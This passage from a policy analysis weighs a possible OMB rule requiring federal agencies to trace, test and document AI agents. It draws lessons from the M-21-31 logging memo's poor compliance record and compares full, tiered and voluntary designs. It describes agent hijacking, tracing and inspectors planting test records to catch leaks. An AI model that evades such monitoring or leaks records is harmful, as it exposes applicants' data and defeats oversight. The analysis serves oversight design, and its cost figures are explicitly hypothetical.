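The best precedent is M-21-31, OMB's 2021 logging memo, which also required agencies to keep particular records by fixed dates. The 23 civilian agencies that GAO reviewed had to reach tier 3, the top level, by August 2023. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that three had done so, three were at tier 1, and 17 were at tier 0, which OMB called "not effective".

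Agencies did better on other duties that came from the same executive order of May 2021:

| Duty | Position in August 2023 |
|---|---|
| Prepare for incidents using CISA's playbook | All 23 agencies had substantially finished, but none had completed every step |
| Install detection software on 80 percent of devices | 16 of 23 agencies reported doing so |
| Reach the top logging tier | 3 of 23 agencies |

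Part of the difference came from how OMB scored the logging duty. An agency reached a tier only when all its systems did, so an agency that had met 98 percent of tier 1's requirements still counted as tier 0.

The duty was also expensive. Officials from 17 agencies cited limited money or resources, and 17 agencies said they needed more storage. One was collecting over 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have needed to collect 70. Twelve agencies cited gaps in technology or complicated older systems, and eight cited staffing. Officials said two years was too little time to secure funding for the people and software. One agency estimated it would need more than nine years without extra money for contractors.

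Even the three successes are weak evidence that the memo worked. Agriculture and the Small Business Administration both attributed their success to work they had begun before OMB issued the memo. Agriculture began its work in response to an earlier OMB memo about merging security operations centers, so a different written duty did help there.

Meeting one duty is also weak evidence that an agency will meet the next. The Department of Agriculture reached the top logging tier, tier 3, and later ran most of its AI uses without an authorization to operate. In June 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Small Business Administration, another tier 3 agency, had not yet fully implemented continuous monitoring and incident response for its cloud systems.

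In 2023, GAO recommended that 19 agencies finish meeting the requirements of OMB's logging memo. According to GAO, all 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026, when OMB replaced the memo. Some agencies may have made more progress than this suggests, because GAO keeps a recommendation open until it sees enough evidence. OMB says the old memo improved basic capabilities, but no comparable group of agencies was exempt from it, so nobody can say how much agencies would have improved without it.

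#### The argument over replacing the memo

OMB dropped the old log retention requirements as unworkable. Hemant Baidwan, a former acting chief information security officer at DHS, called the new memo "a practical reset" in GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security*. John Harmon of Elastic, which sells log-analysis software, praised the freedom the memo gives agencies to design logging around their missions.

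Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House, objected to the timing. In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, Leiserson said that canceling the old rules before the new ones were ready gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more. That estimate is consistent with the schedule, since OMB canceled the old memo on May 22 and the first new maturity deadline is December 18, almost seven months later.

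Chris Henderson of the security company Huntress agreed that the old memo paid too little attention to how critical each system was. But Henderson warned that a risk-based approach could leave agencies with too few logs from vulnerable systems that are not on the priority list.

#### What this predicts for agents

Storage should be a much smaller obstacle for agent traces. The casework agent would produce about 0.1 gigabytes of traces per working day, so it would take 700,000 such agents to reach 70 terabytes a day.

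Staffing and old technology would still cause delays. Agencies need staff to connect each product's traces to their other logs, and people who understand agents to read the alerts. They would probably turn on traces fairly quickly where a vendor offers them, but take much longer to run attack tests and drills.

Agencies would probably also finish the paperwork before they changed their systems. In November, GAO reported on agencies' progress toward "zero trust", an approach to security that checks every request for access, even from inside the network. FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) reports that most large agencies had fully developed plans but only five had implemented the federal guidance. If agencies handled agent duties the same way, many would have a good description of the casework agent's excessive access but would not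 yet have reduced it.

OMB could avoid some of the old memo's mistakes. It could measure the share of an agent's tool calls that appear in its traces, so that an agency at 98 percent would get credit for that coverage. It could also start with a cheap requirement, such as putting a run number on every query and email, and delay expensive ones until agencies have been through a budget cycle.

#### Stale lists and box-ticking

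Another rival view is that written rules about attacks soon go out of date, and agencies then follow the rules instead of doing what would make them safer. USDA OIG (2026) found that 10 of the 32 departmental security directives it reviewed did not reflect recent changes in threats, technology and requirements. The department had no formal process for keeping them current. Lists of attacks on agents can go out of date even faster. Chu notes that several surveys cover papers only up to 2023 or 2024, before researchers found the security flaws in MCP, now a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

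OMB could reduce this problem by leaving the list of attacks out of the rule and instead requiring agencies to use a current public list and note its date. The record of what an agent can read and do would stay useful when attacks changed.

Box-ticking, such as marking most attack categories "not applicable", is harder to prevent. The best safeguard would be for inspectors to repeat the tests for a few randomly chosen records, but this works only if agencies cooperate. In September, GAO reported on data protection at six agencies where staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative, had gained access to systems. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that GAO couldn't establish whether staff had followed security rules, and that two agencies challenged its authority to investigate.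 A rule on agent traces should therefore state that inspectors general and GAO can see them.

### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

Nobody has measured what the four duties would cost, so the figures here are also invented. Suppose the duties take 300 staff hours per agent in the first year, which is $18,000 at $60 an hour. If an exposed record costs an applicant $200 on average, the duties break even by preventing the exposure of 90 applicants' records.

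That is easy to justify for the casework agent as first designed, since one hijacked run could expose 2,000 people. It is much harder to justify for an agent that can reach only 40 people's files, where exposing every file would cost those people $8,000 in total, or an average of $200 each. But if one of them were hiding from an abuser, that average would not reflect the harm to that person.

Delay may cost more than paperwork. The casework agent saves 167 staff hours a day, so delaying its launch by a month, or 21 working days, would lose about 3,500 hours. That is nearly 12 times the work of carrying out the duties, and on the same assumptions it costs as much as exposing about 1,050 people's records. If exposure records waited months for an official's review, the duty could easily do more harm than good. OMB would need to set a deadline for the review as well as for the agency's paperwork.

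Most of the gain may come from one or two controls. For example, the benefits agency could limit its agent's access to the open case without writing seven exposure records. But someone has to notice that the access is too wide, and few agencies would find the best control for every deployment without looking at each one carefully. For simple agents, a one-page checklist might be enough.

#### Who would do the work

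The last rival view is that CISA and the agencies lack the staff for another duty. In GAO's 2023 review, 16 of 24 agencies said they needed more people to respond to incidents. One official thought the responsible team would have to triple in size to meet certain federal requirements. Langevin notes that some chief AI officers hold the job temporarily or alongside unrelated work, and that smaller agencies may struggle to set up even basic processes. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still developing its AI governance procedures.

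CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. In 2026 it still issued a directive on patching, published its logging architecture on schedule and warned agencies about attackers who use agents. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that scrutinizes the executive branch, therefore exaggerates when it says the cuts and other changes have left CISA offering "no meaningful defense" against AI-assisted attacks. But helping agencies follow rules takes more people than writing them. Even before the cuts, CISA's response team gave staffing help to only 14 agencies in fiscal year 2021 and 11 in 2022.

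Staff shortages are a good reason to keep the duty small. NIST could supply templates, and larger departments could test products that smaller agencies also use. But the shortages are also a reason to be cautious about using agents, because an agency without the staff to write ten pages about an agent may also have nobody available to stop it at night.

### Three possible designs

OMB could apply the full duty to every covered agent, vary the duty according to each agent's data and powers, or publish voluntary guidance. All three options are only proposals. The first two would be binding.

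A tiered duty would need a simple way to sort agents. One option is to rate, on the existing FIPS 199 scale, the harm that would result if everything the agent can access leaked, and to check whether the agent can send free text outside the agency or change records.

| Harm if exposed | Agent can do neither | Agent can do at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Light duty | Standard duty |
| High | Standard duty | Full duty |

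The light duty might require a basic trace and a tested way to stop the agent. The standard duty would add the exposure records and the record of compensating controls. The full duty would add independent attack tests before launch and regular drills of the whole escalation ladder.

The casework agent as first designed would fall under the full duty. Once staff had limited it to the open case and form letters, it would need only the light duty. This would encourage the agency to make the changes that protect applicants most and would leave its security staff more time for other agents.

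Agencies might understate an agent's risk to get a lighter duty, just as departments have varied greatly in how they apply the "high-impact" label. The sorting questions make this less likely because an inspector can check an account's permissions and a tool's settings. Henderson's warning about logging also applies here, since an attacker could target the agents that get the least attention. Every tier should therefore include a basic trace, and an agent that passes text to a higher-tier agent should be in that agent's tier.

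| Design | Main advantage | Main drawback | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duty for all covered agents | No agent escapes through a low rating | Uses scarce staff on minor agents | Serious incidents often start with agents that look low-risk |
| Tiered duty | Concentrates work on the most dangerous agents | Depends on honest ratings | A few deployments account for most of the harm, and separate reviewers assign the same tiers |
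| Voluntary guidance | Quick to publish and easy to revise | Agencies in a hurry can ignore it | Agencies adopt the controls about as often without a duty |

The tiered duty looks best on the present evidence. The cost estimates favor it, because the same paperwork is worth far more for an agent that can expose thousands of people than for one that can expose 40. It also suits agencies with few staff. Voluntary guidance would be better if agencies followed it, but the findings at the Departments of Agriculture and Veterans Affairs suggest that some would not.

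OMB could test whether a binding duty adds anything to guidance by introducing the duty in stages. It could publish the guidance for everyone, choose half of the agencies at random to start the duty a year early, and have inspectors plant harmless test files of invented records in both groups. If agents in the early group leaked these records much less often, the duty would have made a difference beyond the guidance. If the two groups did equally well, OMB could keep the guidance and drop the duty. The effect of M-21-31 is still unclear because it applied to every agency at once.
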